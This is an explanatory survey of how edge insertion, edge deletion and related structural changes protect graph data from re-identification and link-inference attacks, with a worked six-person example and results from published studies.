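# Structural defences for graph data: adding edges, deleting edges, injecting nodes and changing subgraphs

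## Graph data and what an attacker can learn from it

A graph consists of nodes and edges, with each edge joining two nodes. The nodes may be people and the edges their friendships, or the nodes may be proteins and the edges their interactions. The survey *Private Graph Data Release* (Li, Purcell and colleagues, 2021) lists tracking disease and uncovering financial fraud among the uses of such data. Owners usually remove names before sharing a graph, but the pattern of connections remains and can be enough for an attacker to work out who someone is, whom they know, or something they have told nobody.

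Structural defences change a graph's pattern of connections before anyone publishes the graph, answers questions about it or trains a model on it. Structural perturbation is the general term for deliberately changing a graph's nodes or edges, as opposed to its attributes or a model's outputs. A defender can add false links (edge insertion) or remove real ones (edge deletion). Node injection means adding fake nodes and joining them to real ones, and subgraph perturbation means changing a node's whole neighbourhood, or another connected part of the graph, as one unit. All of these make the graph less useful to honest users, who need much of the same structure that attackers exploit.

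### A graph of six people

Take six people, A to F, with eight friendships: AB, AC, BC, BD, CD, BE, CE and EF. B and C want to keep their friendship quiet, so BC is a sensitive link, a real connection that the defender wants to hide. The adjacency matrix of a graph has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they do not. For these six people it looks like this:

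| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **E** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A node's degree is its number of edges, which equals the sum of its row. Only E has degree 3 and only F has degree 1, so anyone who knows their degrees can find them in a copy of the graph without names. Matching an unnamed node to a known person by its structure is called re-identification.

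Hiding which node represents which person does not necessarily hide who knows whom. B and C both have degree 4, and swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell them apart from its structure. But an attacker who knows that B and C have four friends each can infer that they are the two degree-4 nodes, and the edge between those nodes shows that B and C are friends.

The common neighbours of two nodes are the nodes that share an edge with both. B and C have three (A, D and E), more than any other pair here. In social networks, people with many friends in common are often friends themselves, so a high count suggests an edge even to an attacker who cannot see it. Link inference is an attack that predicts whether two nodes are connected, using a released graph or a model's outputs. Attackers can also use homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other,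 to guess a friendship from similar profiles or a private attribute from the attributes of someone's friends.

### How a graph neural network uses edges

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's representation by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours, a process known as message passing. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, describes a layer as two steps: gather the features of the node and its neighbours, then pass the result through a non-linear function. The last layer turns each node's numbers into class probabilities, for example the probability that an account is fake. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of GNN, one layer is

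$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\right)$$

where $H^{(k)}$ holds one row of numbers per node and starts out as the nodes' features. $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge from every node to itself, rescaled so that nodes of high degree do not swamp the rest. Training sets the weights $W^{(k)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function.

Each layer carries information across one edge. With two layers, F's output depends on F, E, B and C, but not on A or D, which are three steps away. The trained model also uses edges when someone queries it. Khosla found that changing only the neighbourhood supplied at query time can significantly alter the model's outputs, even though its weights stay fixed. A defender can therefore change what a model reveals by changing edges, but this can easily damage its predictions.

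### What attackers want and what they can see

Liu, Das and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis on Graphs and Social Networks*, treat identity disclosure and link disclosure as separate problems. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, argue that the danger of finding someone's node lies in what the attacker can then learn about the person, since finding it proves only that the person belongs to the network. In a network of sexual relationships that records gender, a single edge can reveal a person's sexual orientation, and the node's degree gives their number of partners. Private attributes can also leak from a graph that doesn't record such relationships. Li and colleagues cite work that predicted sexual orientation with good accuracy from an easily available social graph.

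Membership in a dataset can also be secret. An attacker may know everyone in a population and want to learn which of them a health study traced. Khosla calls this membership inference when the evidence comes from a trained model.

Other attackers want a usable copy of the graph rather than information about any individual. He, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a single edge in a chemical network may represent an expensive experiment, so the owner may regard the edges as intellectual property. These attackers can tolerate errors as long as the copy still supports analysis or training.

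An attacker's access matters as much as their motive. Someone who holds the released graph can count degrees, search for patterns and compare it with other graphs indefinitely without the owner knowing. Someone with black-box access to a model sees only its outputs, usually a list of class probabilities for each node. He et al. give the example of a social network that uses another company's software to detect fake accounts and sends that company the predictions for debugging. The company receives numbers computed from the friendship graph without receiving the graph itself.

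Attackers in either position may also have outside knowledge of the nodes' attributes, part of the true graph, or a similar graph. Claiming that a defence hides an edge means little without specifying the attacker's access and knowledge.

### Why removing names fails

Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, showed how an attacker can identify people in a graph published without names by adding accounts before its release. The attacker opens a few accounts on the network, links them to one another in a random pattern, and connects each target to a different small set of them. Once the graph is published, the attacker searches for the planted pattern and uses it to find each target, which is the only node outside the pattern linked to exactly its assigned set of accounts. The attacker can then see any edge between two targets.

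To make the search fast, the attacker also links the accounts in a chain, $x_1$ to $x_2$ to $x_3$ and so on. The search starts at every node with the same degree as $x_1$ and extends the chain one node at a time. It drops a candidate as soon as its degree or its edges to earlier nodes in the chain don't match those of the corresponding account.

The pattern has to be unique in a graph that the attacker has not yet seen. Chance takes care of this. Apart from the chain, each pair among the $k$ new accounts gets an edge with probability 1/2, so a given sequence of $k$ existing nodes matches the pattern with probability $2^{-(k-1)(k-2)/2}$. A network of $n$ nodes contains fewer than $n^k$ such sequences. The exponent in the first expression grows with the square of $k$, and the product of the two therefore shrinks towards zero once $k$ is somewhat above $2\log_2 n$. (Groups that mix real and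 planted nodes need a longer argument, with the same result.)

Backstrom and colleagues ran the attack on the friendship graph of the blogging site LiveJournal, which had 4.4 million nodes and 77 million edges, after removing the user names. For a network of that size, $2\log_2 n$ comes to about 44 accounts, but seven were enough in practice. With seven accounts of unremarkable degree, they could identify about 70 targets on average, and so determine whether an edge existed between each of the 2,415 pairs of targets. The seven accounts were identifiable by their degrees, as E and F are in the graph of six. Their internal pattern did not make them unique, because every possible seven-node pattern containing such a chain already occurred somewhere on LiveJournal.

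The attack also has a version that requires no preparation. A user and a few friends pool what they know about their own links and look for themselves in the published graph. Groups of three or four could often locate themselves, but they could then identify only some of their own contacts, not targets of their choice.

Planted accounts may be detectable because real users seldom link back to strangers. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that in a version of LiveJournal that kept the direction of links, no genuine group of seven accounts had both the required chain and no incoming links, so a data owner could look for groups that do. *Robust active attacks on social graphs* (2018) reports that a fairly small number of changes to the graph, even arbitrary ones, can prevent the original attack from recovering the planted pattern. It then presents a version designed to tolerate such changes.

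An attacker who has a second network does not need to create fake accounts on a large scale. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched an anonymous Twitter graph against Flickr, the photo-sharing site, using structure alone. Their method starts from a few known matches and uses each new match to help find the next. It re-identified a third of the people who verifiably had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12%, even though less than 15% of these people's relationships overlapped between the two networks. Since the method works despite such large differences, altering a few edges is unlikely to stop it.

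Backstrom and colleagues warned against responding to their paper with patches for the particular attacks it described. They argued that a real safeguard must start by defining a privacy breach and the attacker's powers, and they pointed to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect what the owner releases. Many structural defences offer no such limit and are justified instead by experiments with particular attacks.

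### Stealing links from a model's answers

An attacker can still infer edges when the owner keeps the graph private and releases only a model. A GNN mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, so two connected nodes tend to receive similar class probabilities. The simplest attack by He and colleagues relies only on this similarity. The attacker queries the model for two nodes, measures the distance between their class probabilities, and takes a small distance as a sign of an edge.

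They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true link above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the best of eight distance measures, the AUC was 0.959 on Citeseer, a graph of citations between publications, and 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. Outside knowledge helped a good deal where the outputs alone gave weak results. On ENZYMES, an attacker who also knew half of the true links could train a classifier on them and reach 0.882.

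AUC is an average over pairs, so it can mislead about any one of them. Suppose an attacker scores every pair in the six-person graph by its number of common neighbours. Comparing each of the eight linked pairs with each of the seven unlinked ones gives 56 comparisons. The linked pair scores higher in 26 of them, counting a tie as half. The AUC is therefore 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, even though BC, the one link that matters, has the highest score of any pair.

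A high AUC can also exaggerate the threat to a whole graph. To test their attack, He and colleagues used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, but in most real graphs nearly all pairs are unlinked. When they let a clustering method choose the cut-off on Citeseer, the attack had a recall of 0.991 (the share of real links that it found) and a precision of 0.788 (the share of its guesses that were right). This means it also flagged about 27% of the unlinked pairs. At the same error rates, in a graph where 1% of pairs share an edge, fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs would be real links. An attacker could still learn something about one suspected friendship, but most of the links in a copy of the whole graph would be false.

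Attacks that rely on similarity also miss links between nodes that the model classifies differently. Zhang (2024) raises this objection to earlier attacks in *LinkThief* and adds structural features learned from both a leaked part of the target graph and a separate graph the attacker already has.

*LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) infers edges by measuring how much each node influences a GNN's predictions for other nodes. One party, Bob, holds the node features and another, Alice, holds the edges. Alice trains the GNN and lets Bob query it. Bob submits the features of all the nodes that interest him and records the class probabilities he gets back. He then scales up the features of one node, $v$, by a small fraction $\Delta$ and queries again. For every other node $u$, the change in its class probabilities divided by $\Delta$ gives the influence of $v$ on $u$. Bob repeats this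 for each node, ranks all pairs by influence, and declares the top ones linked. He chooses how many based on his guess at the graph's density, the share of pairs that have an edge.

The six-person graph shows why this works if we replace the GNN with a plain average, in which each layer sets a node's number to the mean of its own and its neighbours' numbers. After one layer, raising B's number by 1 raises C's by 0.2, because C averages five values, and leaves F's unchanged. After two layers, the same change raises C's number by 0.26 and also raises F's by 0.125, through E. A still has no effect on F. Wu and colleagues proved that, for GCNs in general, nodes more than $k$ steps apart have no influence on each other in a model of $k$ layers. Within that range, they observed that linked pairs usually influence each other more than unlinked pairs do, but they have no guarantee of this.

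They tested the attack mainly in the inductive setting, where a model answers queries about nodes absent from training, and drew 500 nodes at a time. When Bob knew the true density, precision was 71.8% and recall 78.5% on a graph of Russian users of the streaming site Twitch. On PPI, a set of protein-interaction graphs, the figures were 89.5% and 91.9%. When he assumed twice the true density on the Twitch graph, recall rose to 95.0% but precision fell to 43.5%. The attack was much weaker on some targets. For well-connected nodes in a graph of Flickr images, precision was only 14.9% when Bob assumed a quarter of the true density.

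Alice might notice, because Bob has to submit the same nodes repeatedly with one of them slightly altered. She could cap the number of queries, but Wu and colleagues stress that this kind of detection is not guaranteed.

Wu and colleagues found almost none of the links in the Twitch and PPI graphs when they compared outputs for similarity at the true density. However, *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports successful attacks in the inductive setting from class probabilities alone, with no knowledge of the graph's structure. The two findings need not conflict, since Wu and colleagues' comparison used a plain distance with no training, which is only one way to exploit the probabilities.

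### Measuring usefulness and testing a defence

A defence should be judged by how much protection it gives for a given loss of utility, where utility is how well the changed graph still serves its legitimate uses. An empty graph would defeat all these attacks but would have no utility.

A defender can measure utility by comparing the same statistics before and after the change. Li and colleagues list the usual ones: the degree distribution, counts of small patterns such as triangles, distances between nodes, and centrality, which scores how important a node's position is. The six-person graph has an average degree of 2.67, three triangles (ABC, BCD and BCE) and a longest shortest path of three steps, from A or D to F. All three triangles contain the edge BC, so deleting it removes every triangle in the graph.

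The other way is to run the task people want the graph for. For a GNN, this usually means measuring accuracy, the share of nodes it classifies correctly, or the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The two approaches can give conflicting results. Losing the triangles may barely affect a classifier's accuracy, while a sociologist studying friendship groups would find the graph useless.

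Protection is harder to measure, because the defender does not know which attack will come. Defenders often train a surrogate attacker, an attack model used to tune the defence. The defender changes some edges, checks how well the surrogate still finds the sensitive links, and adjusts. Success against the surrogate is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who works differently, or who first tries to identify the changes and undo them. On the Twitch graph, a defender whose surrogate compared outputs for similarity would have found nothing to fix, even though Wu and colleagues' method could recover more than three-quarters of the links from the same model.

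## Adding edges

Each false link a defender adds raises the degree of the two nodes it joins. An attacker who knows how many friends someone has may then find several nodes with that degree, or none. False links also make real ones deniable, because any link an attacker sees could be false.

How much that denial helps depends on the share of released links that are false. If an owner adds $f$ false links to $m$ real ones, a link picked at random from the released graph is real with probability $m/(m+f)$. Adding one false link to the eight real ones in the six-person graph makes that probability 8/9, or 89%. *Privacy and Spectral Analysis of Social Network Randomization* (Ying, 2011) compares this kind of figure with the attacker's confidence before seeing the graph, which is the share of all pairs that are really linked. Here that share is 8/15, so seeing a link raises the attacker's confidence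 from 53% to 89%.

Adding links makes only the presence of a link deniable. If the owner only adds links, two people with no link in the released graph had none in the original either.

### k-degree anonymity

Liu and Terzi (2008), in *Towards Identity Anonymization on Graphs*, gave a systematic method for making nodes harder to identify by degree. They call a graph k-degree anonymous if every node has the same degree as at least $k-1$ others. Adding every possible edge would meet this condition but make the graph useless, so they try to meet it by adding as few edges as possible. Their method first chooses new degrees and then looks for edges that produce them.

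To choose the degrees, sort the nodes from highest degree to lowest, $d(1) \ge d(2) \ge \dots \ge d(n)$, and cut the list into groups of at least $k$. Adding edges can only raise degrees, so everyone in a group has to rise to the group's highest. Putting nodes $i$ to $j$ in one group therefore costs

$$I(i,j) = \sum_{\ell=i}^{j} \bigl(d(i) - d(\ell)\bigr)$$

The best places to cut come from dynamic programming, which solves short lists first and reuses the answers for longer ones. Let $D(i)$ be the lowest cost for the first $i$ nodes. With fewer than $2k$ nodes there is room for only one group, so $D(i) = I(1,i)$. For longer lists,

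$$D(i) = \min\Bigl\{\, I(1,i),\ \min_{k \le t \le i-k} \bigl[D(t) + I(t+1,i)\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

where $t$ is the position of the last cut. A group of $2k$ or more can always split in two at no extra cost, so the algorithm needs to check only a few values of $t$ for each $i$. Every new edge raises two degrees, and the number of edges to add is therefore half the final cost.

In the six-person graph the sorted degrees are 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, for B, C, E, A, D and F. With $k=2$, the first three nodes cost 1 (raising E to 4), and so do the first four (leaving E at 3 and raising A to 3). Cutting after either the third or the fourth node then gives a total of 2, or one new edge:

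| Groups | New degrees (B, C, E, A, D, F) | Nodes that need a link | Edge to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCE, ADF | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | E and F | EF, which already exists |
| BC, EA, DF | 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 | A and F | FA |

Adding edges alone cannot produce the first sequence, but adding edge FA produces the second. Adding FD instead would work equally well, since A and D have the same degree. Adding both gives 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, which is also 2-degree anonymous and hides F among four people instead of two, but it adds two edges to a graph that had eight.

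For the second step, Liu and Terzi use the Supergraph procedure. It picks a node that still needs links and joins it to the nodes that need the most, skipping its existing neighbours, and repeats this until every node has its new degree. Supergraph can fail even when a solution exists. The program then slightly raises the degree of one low-degree node in its input, computes new target degrees and tries again. It starts with low-degree nodes because they usually share their degrees with many others already and need no new links, which leaves the few high-degree nodes with no nodes to connect to. The loop always ends, in the worst case with a complete graph.

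There can be a large gap between the number of new edges the degree sequence requires and the number the graph needs. With $k=3$, the only sequence for the six people with the smallest total increase in degree is 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, which again requires adding EF, an edge that already exists. The smallest set of additions that works has four edges: BF, CF, AE and DE. They give B, C and E degree 5 and the other three people degree 3, but increase the number of edges by half. Liu and Terzi found that such gaps were small on most of their test graphs. The exception was a synthetic graph with a few nodes of very high and very different degrees, where Supergraph added many more edges than the degree sequence alone required.

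Other versions, which can also drop some real edges, kept between 83% and 99% of the original edges on average, depending on the graph. When the target degrees could go down as well as up, the total change in degrees fell to about a third.

### Noise on pairs of degrees

In *Sharing Graphs using Differentially Private Graph Models*, Sala, Zhao and colleagues start from a more detailed description of the graph. For each pair of degrees, they count the edges that join a node of one degree to a node of the other. In the six-person graph, four edges join degrees 2 and 4, two join degrees 3 and 4, one joins degrees 1 and 3, and one (BC) joins the two nodes of degree 4. They add random noise to these counts and then build a graph to match the noisy counts.

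The noise is meant to provide edge differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one edge changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, means stronger privacy. The amount of noise needed depends on how much one edge can change the counts. For example, adding FA raises the degrees of A and F, so the existing edges AB, AC and EF each move from one count to another. Each move lowers one count by one and raises another by one, which makes six changes, and counting FA itself makes a seventh. In general, a new edge between nodes of degrees $d$ and $d'$ changes the counts by a total of up to $2(d+d')+1$, which is at most $4d_{\max}+1$ if $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph.

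Sala and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with scale $(4d_{\max}+1)/\varepsilon$. For the six-person graph with $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has an average size of 17, while the largest count is 4.

Real graphs have larger counts but also much larger maximum degrees, and the first version of the method distorted them badly. The improved version sorts the degree pairs by the larger of the two degrees, divides them into groups, and sets the noise in each group by that group's highest degree. Most pairs then need far less noise, which cut the error by a factor of ten. A smoothing step removed about half of the remaining error.

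Even so, the graph generator failed on larger graphs when $\varepsilon$ was below 1, and the published comparisons use values from 5 to 100. At $\varepsilon = 5$ one edge may change the probability of an output by a factor of 148, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ by a factor of 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak. *Preserving Differential Privacy in Degree-Correlation based Graph Generation* describes a later generator that also works from degree pairs. It gives a strict guarantee with less noise by using smooth sensitivity, which fits the noise more closely to the particular graph.

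Sala and colleagues generate a new graph from the noisy counts. The version in SecGraph, a software package for testing anonymisation methods, starts from the real graph, adds edges between randomly chosen users and deletes a few until the counts match. Only SecGraph's version is edge insertion, and it keeps nearly all the real edges. The privacy proof covers graphs built from the noisy counts alone, so it does not cover SecGraph's version, which also uses the real edges.

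### How many edges these methods add

Zhang, Humbert and colleagues (2017), in *CTRL+Z*, ran SecGraph's versions of both methods on a network of Enron emails (36,692 users) and two Facebook graphs (63,731 and 4,039 users). The table gives the edges added and deleted as percentages of the original edge count.

| Method and setting | Larger Facebook: added / deleted | Enron: added / deleted | Smaller Facebook: added / deleted |
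|---|---|---|---|
| k-degree anonymity, $k=50$ | 4.1 / 1.9 | 22.1 / 9.8 | 33.7 / 15.0 |
| k-degree anonymity, $k=75$ | 6.3 / 2.9 | 30.6 / 13.6 | 47.1 / 20.0 |
| k-degree anonymity, $k=100$ | 8.8 / 4.0 | 43.7 / 20.0 | 63.1 / 26.5 |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=100$ | 20.4 / 2.7 | 60.8 / 3.8 | 14.7 / 2.9 |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=50$ | 53.5 / 0.9 | 144.2 / 1.3 | 16.8 / 3.6 |
| Sala method, $\varepsilon=10$ | 120.9 / 1.7 | 218.8 / 0.2 | 22.5 / 4.9 |

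How much k-degree anonymity changes a graph depends heavily on the graph. In the larger Facebook graph, most users already shared their degree with many others, so little had to change. Groups of 100 users with the same degree are much harder to form in the smaller one, which has 4,039 people. The Sala method, by contrast, made its smallest changes on the smaller Facebook graph. Its noise is negative as often as positive, but SecGraph's version deleted at most 4.9% of the edges, and nearly all its changes were additions.

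These figures also show how plausibly a user can deny a link. After k-degree anonymity with $k=50$, only about 4% of the links in the larger Facebook graph are false. Without the graph, an attacker would give two random users a 0.04% chance of being friends; a visible link raises that to 96%. With the heaviest insertion in the table, on Enron at $\varepsilon=10$, about 31% of the visible links are real. Denial is much more plausible there, but two users with a visible link are still more than a thousand times as likely to be connected as a random pair. These are averages over all links, and an attacker who can recognise implausible links will do better.

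### What false links do to the graph

Adding edges most directly increases the graph's density. In the Enron graph at $\varepsilon=10$, the average user goes from 10 contacts to about 32, so anyone using the released graph to study how many people employees write to would greatly overestimate the number.

Adding edges can shorten paths but never lengthen them. In the six-person graph, FA cuts the distance between A and F from three steps to one, and the average distance between two people from 1.60 to 1.47. Bonchi, Gionis and Tassa, in *Identity Obfuscation in Graphs Through the Information Theoretic Lens*, explain that this matters more in large networks because a random link between distant parts of the graph brings everyone on both sides closer together. Removing a link usually does less damage, because other routes remain. Liu and Terzi saw the largest drops in path length in synthetic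 graphs made of many dense, nearly separate clusters. The nodes connecting these clusters had unusually high degrees, and the method disguised them by linking other clusters directly to them.

Adding a false link can raise or lower clustering. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. A false link between two people with friends in common creates new triangles and tends to raise the coefficient, while one between people with no friends in common lowers it. A and F have no friends in common, so adding FA leaves the number of triangles at three but lowers A's coefficient from 1 to 1/3. The average over all six people falls from 0.56 to 0.44, counting F's coefficient as zero both before and after.

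In Liu and Terzi's experiments the average coefficient usually changed little. The largest shift was 0.24, in a co-author graph whose original value was 0.64, and was produced by a version that rebuilds the graph and then swaps edges to resemble the original. Supergraph left the same graph's coefficient almost unchanged. The distribution of degrees changed more. In the co-author graph, the share of authors with degree $d$ falls roughly as $d^{-2.07}$. At $k=100$ the exponent fell from 2.07 to 1.22 in every version that can only raise the target degrees, because these versions all aim for the same degree sequence. It was 1.92 in the version that can also lower them.

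An average can hide large changes for individual users. Zhang and colleagues counted the triangles around each user before and after anonymization, and compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are proportional. On the larger Facebook graph, k-degree anonymity with $k=50$ scored 0.757, although it added only 4.1% as many edges as the original graph had. The Sala method at $\varepsilon=10$ added 120.9% and scored 0.849.

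The number of added edges is therefore a poor guide to the damage, probably because k-degree anonymity concentrates its changes on the users with the most friends, whose degrees are furthest apart and who belong to many triangles. The comparison also makes heavy insertion look less damaging than it is, because cosine similarity ignores overall size, so doubling every user's triangle count would still score 1. The damage also depends on which users are linked. When Zhang and colleagues chose endpoints that made the false links resemble real ones, the score for $k=50$ rose to 0.961.

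### What stays exposed

Liu and Terzi argue that disguising everyone's identity in a graph removes the need to hide sensitive relationships. The six-person graph is a counterexample. After edge FA is added, B and C are still the only people with four friends, so anyone who knows their degrees can tell that they are friends with each other.

A larger $k$ does not solve this. Suppose an attacker knows that B and C had four friends each and that the owner only added links. In the 3-degree anonymous version, the attacker can narrow them down to the three nodes of degree 5, which are all linked to one another. B and C can deny being friends only by saying that their link may be one of the four false links among twelve.

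Attackers who know more than degrees can still identify people after edges are added. In the original graph, A and D each had two friends with four friends each, and the two were structurally indistinguishable. Adding the edge FA leaves only D fitting that description, which makes D easier to find. Bonchi and colleagues list stronger conditions that protect against attackers with such knowledge, including one met by adding edges until every node's immediate neighbourhood has at least $k$ matching copies.

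Protecting a graph against attackers who plant accounts in it requires another anonymity condition. *Anonymising social graphs in the presence of active attackers* (2018) presents a family of methods that add edges until the graph reaches a chosen level of anonymity against these attackers, with a proven upper limit on the number of edges added.

These defences leave plenty of real structure for an attacker with a second network to match. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, at least 73% of the original edges survived k-degree anonymity and at least 95% survived the Sala method. Narayanan and Shmatikov's matching of Twitter to Flickr worked even though the relationships in the two networks overlapped by less than 15%.

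Adding false links elsewhere in the graph also does little to protect the link BC from someone who can only query a model. In the two-layer averaging model used earlier to illustrate the attack by Wu and colleagues, adding the link FA lowers B's influence on C only from 0.26 to 0.25.

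## Deleting edges

The obvious way for a data owner to hide the friendship between B and C is to delete the edge BC before releasing the graph. A missing edge then no longer proves that two people are unconnected. But if the owner only deletes edges, every remaining edge is real, and an attacker can use those edges to infer which ones were deleted.

### Scoring the missing links

People who form a link often already share a neighbour, a pattern that *Differentially Private Link Prediction With Protected Connections* (2019) calls triad completion. An attacker can therefore score every pair with no visible link by its common neighbours and guess that the highest-scoring pairs have hidden links. Four scores are standard. In their formulas, $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours of node $x$, and $d_z$ is the degree of node $z$.

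| Score for nodes $x$ and $y$ | Formula |
|---|---|
| Common neighbours | $\lvert N(x) \cap N(y) \rvert$ |
| Jaccard | $\lvert N(x) \cap N(y) \rvert \,/\, \lvert N(x) \cup N(y) \rvert$ |
| Adamic–Adar | $\sum_{z \in N(x) \cap N(y)} 1/\log d_z$ |
| Resource allocation | $\sum_{z \in N(x) \cap N(y)} 1/d_z$ |

The Jaccard score of two nodes is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number of distinct neighbours that either has. Adamic–Adar and resource allocation give more weight to shared neighbours with few links, because two people who both know someone with few contacts are more likely to know each other than two people who both follow a celebrity. Resource allocation reduces the weight of highly connected neighbours more than Adamic–Adar does.

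After the owner deletes BC from the six-person graph, the eight unlinked pairs score as follows (using natural logarithms):

| Pair | Common neighbours | Jaccard | Adamic–Adar | Resource allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 3 | 1.00 | 3.80 | 1.33 |
| AD | 2 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| AE, DE | 2 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 0.67 |
| BF, CF | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| AF, DF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BC has the highest value on every score, although AD ties with it on Jaccard because A and D have exactly the same friends. Deleting BC did not lower any of its scores. Three are unchanged because A, D and E are still friends with both B and C. The Jaccard score rose from 0.6 to 1 because B and C no longer count as each other's neighbours.

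To hide the link better, the owner has to delete some of the edges around it. Deleting AB and BD as well leaves E as the only common neighbour of B and C. BC then ties with five other pairs (AD, AE, BF, CF and DE) at one common neighbour each, and an attacker using that score can only pick among the six at random. In total, this removes three of the graph's eight edges. Deleting a fourth edge, either BE or CE, would remove the last common neighbour and leave no path between B and C.

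Deleting the wrong edge can make a hidden link easier to infer. If the owner deletes EF as well as BC, E has only two friends left, B and C, and becomes stronger evidence of a link between them. The Adamic–Adar score of BC rises from 3.80 to 4.33, and its resource-allocation score from 1.33 to 1.50.

### How well hidden links stay hidden

Deleted links leave similar traces in large graphs. In *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid an arbitrary 10% of the links in several graphs. In the citation graph Cora, pairs with a hidden link were 3.2 steps apart on average, against 7.0 for pairs with no link. In a social network of LastFM music listeners, the averages were 2.5 and 5.6. Pairs with a hidden link were also less likely to have no path between them (16% on Cora, against 25% for unlinked pairs). The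 links that people choose to hide may be less typical than links picked arbitrarily. Two people having an affair, for example, may have few friends in common.

Training a model on the reduced graph does not solve the problem either. In *Lethe*, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) tested methods for making a trained GNN forget particular edges. As a baseline, they deleted 5% of the edges and trained a new model from scratch. They then gave an attacker this model and the remaining graph, and measured how well a version of He and colleagues' similarity attack could distinguish deleted edges from pairs of nodes that were never linked. The AUC ranged from 0.587 on a graph of computer products bought together to 0.833 on a large citation graph. With the edges left in during training, the AUCs on these graphs were 0.525 and 0.833, so deleting them gave no protection on either graph. Two nodes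 with similar features and shared neighbours get similar outputs whether or not the model was trained with an edge between them.

### Recovering a whole type of link

An owner may also want to hide every edge of one type. In a knowledge graph, each edge has a direction and a type, such as "has genre" for an edge from a film to a genre. Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026), in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, tested whether an attacker can recover edges of a type the owner has suppressed. They used FB15k-237, a public dataset of 14,541 entities, 237 relation types and about 310,000 facts about films, sport, music and people. The attacker sees all edges of the other types and knows some of the suppressed edges, perhaps from an earlier release. The entities carry anonymous identifiers, so the attacker cannot look up a film's genre.

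The attacker trains a classifier on the known links, using five numbers for each pair of entities: the degree of each entity, the number of visible links of the suppressed type that each one has, and the Jaccard score of their neighbourhoods. In the simpler version of the attack, the candidates are all pairs that appear together in some public fact. The AUC for film genres was 0.999, but this test was easy because many of the 283,831 candidate pairs obviously had nothing to do with films and genres.

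The second version is more realistic. The attacker knows the genres of 70% of the films and tries to infer those of the rest. To find candidates, they train a model that represents each relation type as a list of numbers, then pick the types most similar to the suppressed one. Entities that take part in those relations become candidate films or genres. This step found 99.8% of the films that had a genre. The classifier then ranked the candidate genres for each film, and the top-ranked genre was correct for 74% of the 563 films with hidden genres.

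For award nominations, the first choice was correct for 46% of 112 entities. The attack failed completely on a relation with only 122 links in the whole graph, although the test covered just three entities.

Links to popular genres were much easier to recover. Bouguerra and colleagues split the films into four groups by the average popularity of their genres. The attacker's first choice was correct for 43% of films in the least popular group, 74% and 90% in the middle two, and 92% in the most popular. They explain that a popular genre is in a dense part of the graph, which gives the attacker more evidence.

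A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the classifier favours popular genres. The two numbers that describe a film are the same for every candidate genre, so only three others can change the ranking, and two of those measure the genre's popularity. An attacker who guesses "drama" for most films will often be right about dramas and wrong about film noir. Bouguerra and colleagues compared their attack with random guessing, not with always naming the most popular genre, so it is hard to say how much the rest of the structure contributed. Either way, a correct guess would give the film's owner reason to worry.

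Edges in sparse parts of a graph can be more exposed than edges in dense parts. D'Angelo and colleagues also ran the influence attack LinkTeller on models that were supposed to have forgotten certain edges. On four of their five graphs, its AUC was about 0.75 to 0.85 for edges in sparse areas, whichever forgetting method they used. For edges in dense areas, it was between 0.38 and 0.64. They argue that many other paths in a dense area carry the same information and absorb the change, while a deletion in a sparse area leaves a noticeable local mark. An owner who protects only the edges between popular nodes would therefore miss the ones this attack finds most easily.

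### When deletion does hide a link

Deleting edges works when it leaves nothing nearby that an attacker could use to recover them. Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, studied a graph of offshore companies built from the Panama Papers and four other leaks. He removed all 84,172 links between companies and their real owners, then tried to predict them from the links that remained, such as those to directors and registered addresses.

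About a fifth of the removed links had an owner with no other links, and the AUC for these was exactly 0.5. Bingham proved that no method based on structure alone can do better, because two people with no links are structurally interchangeable and any such method must give them the same score. A method that also used names or other attributes could tell them apart, but in this dataset those attributes helped in only about 7% of cases.

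Recovery was better for owners with more links. The AUC was 0.559 for owners with one other link and 0.955 for those with at least 41. Recovery also depended on whether those links led back to the company. In the Pandora Papers, the AUC was still 0.5 for owners with 16 to 40 other links, because hardly any of them had a short path to the company they owned.

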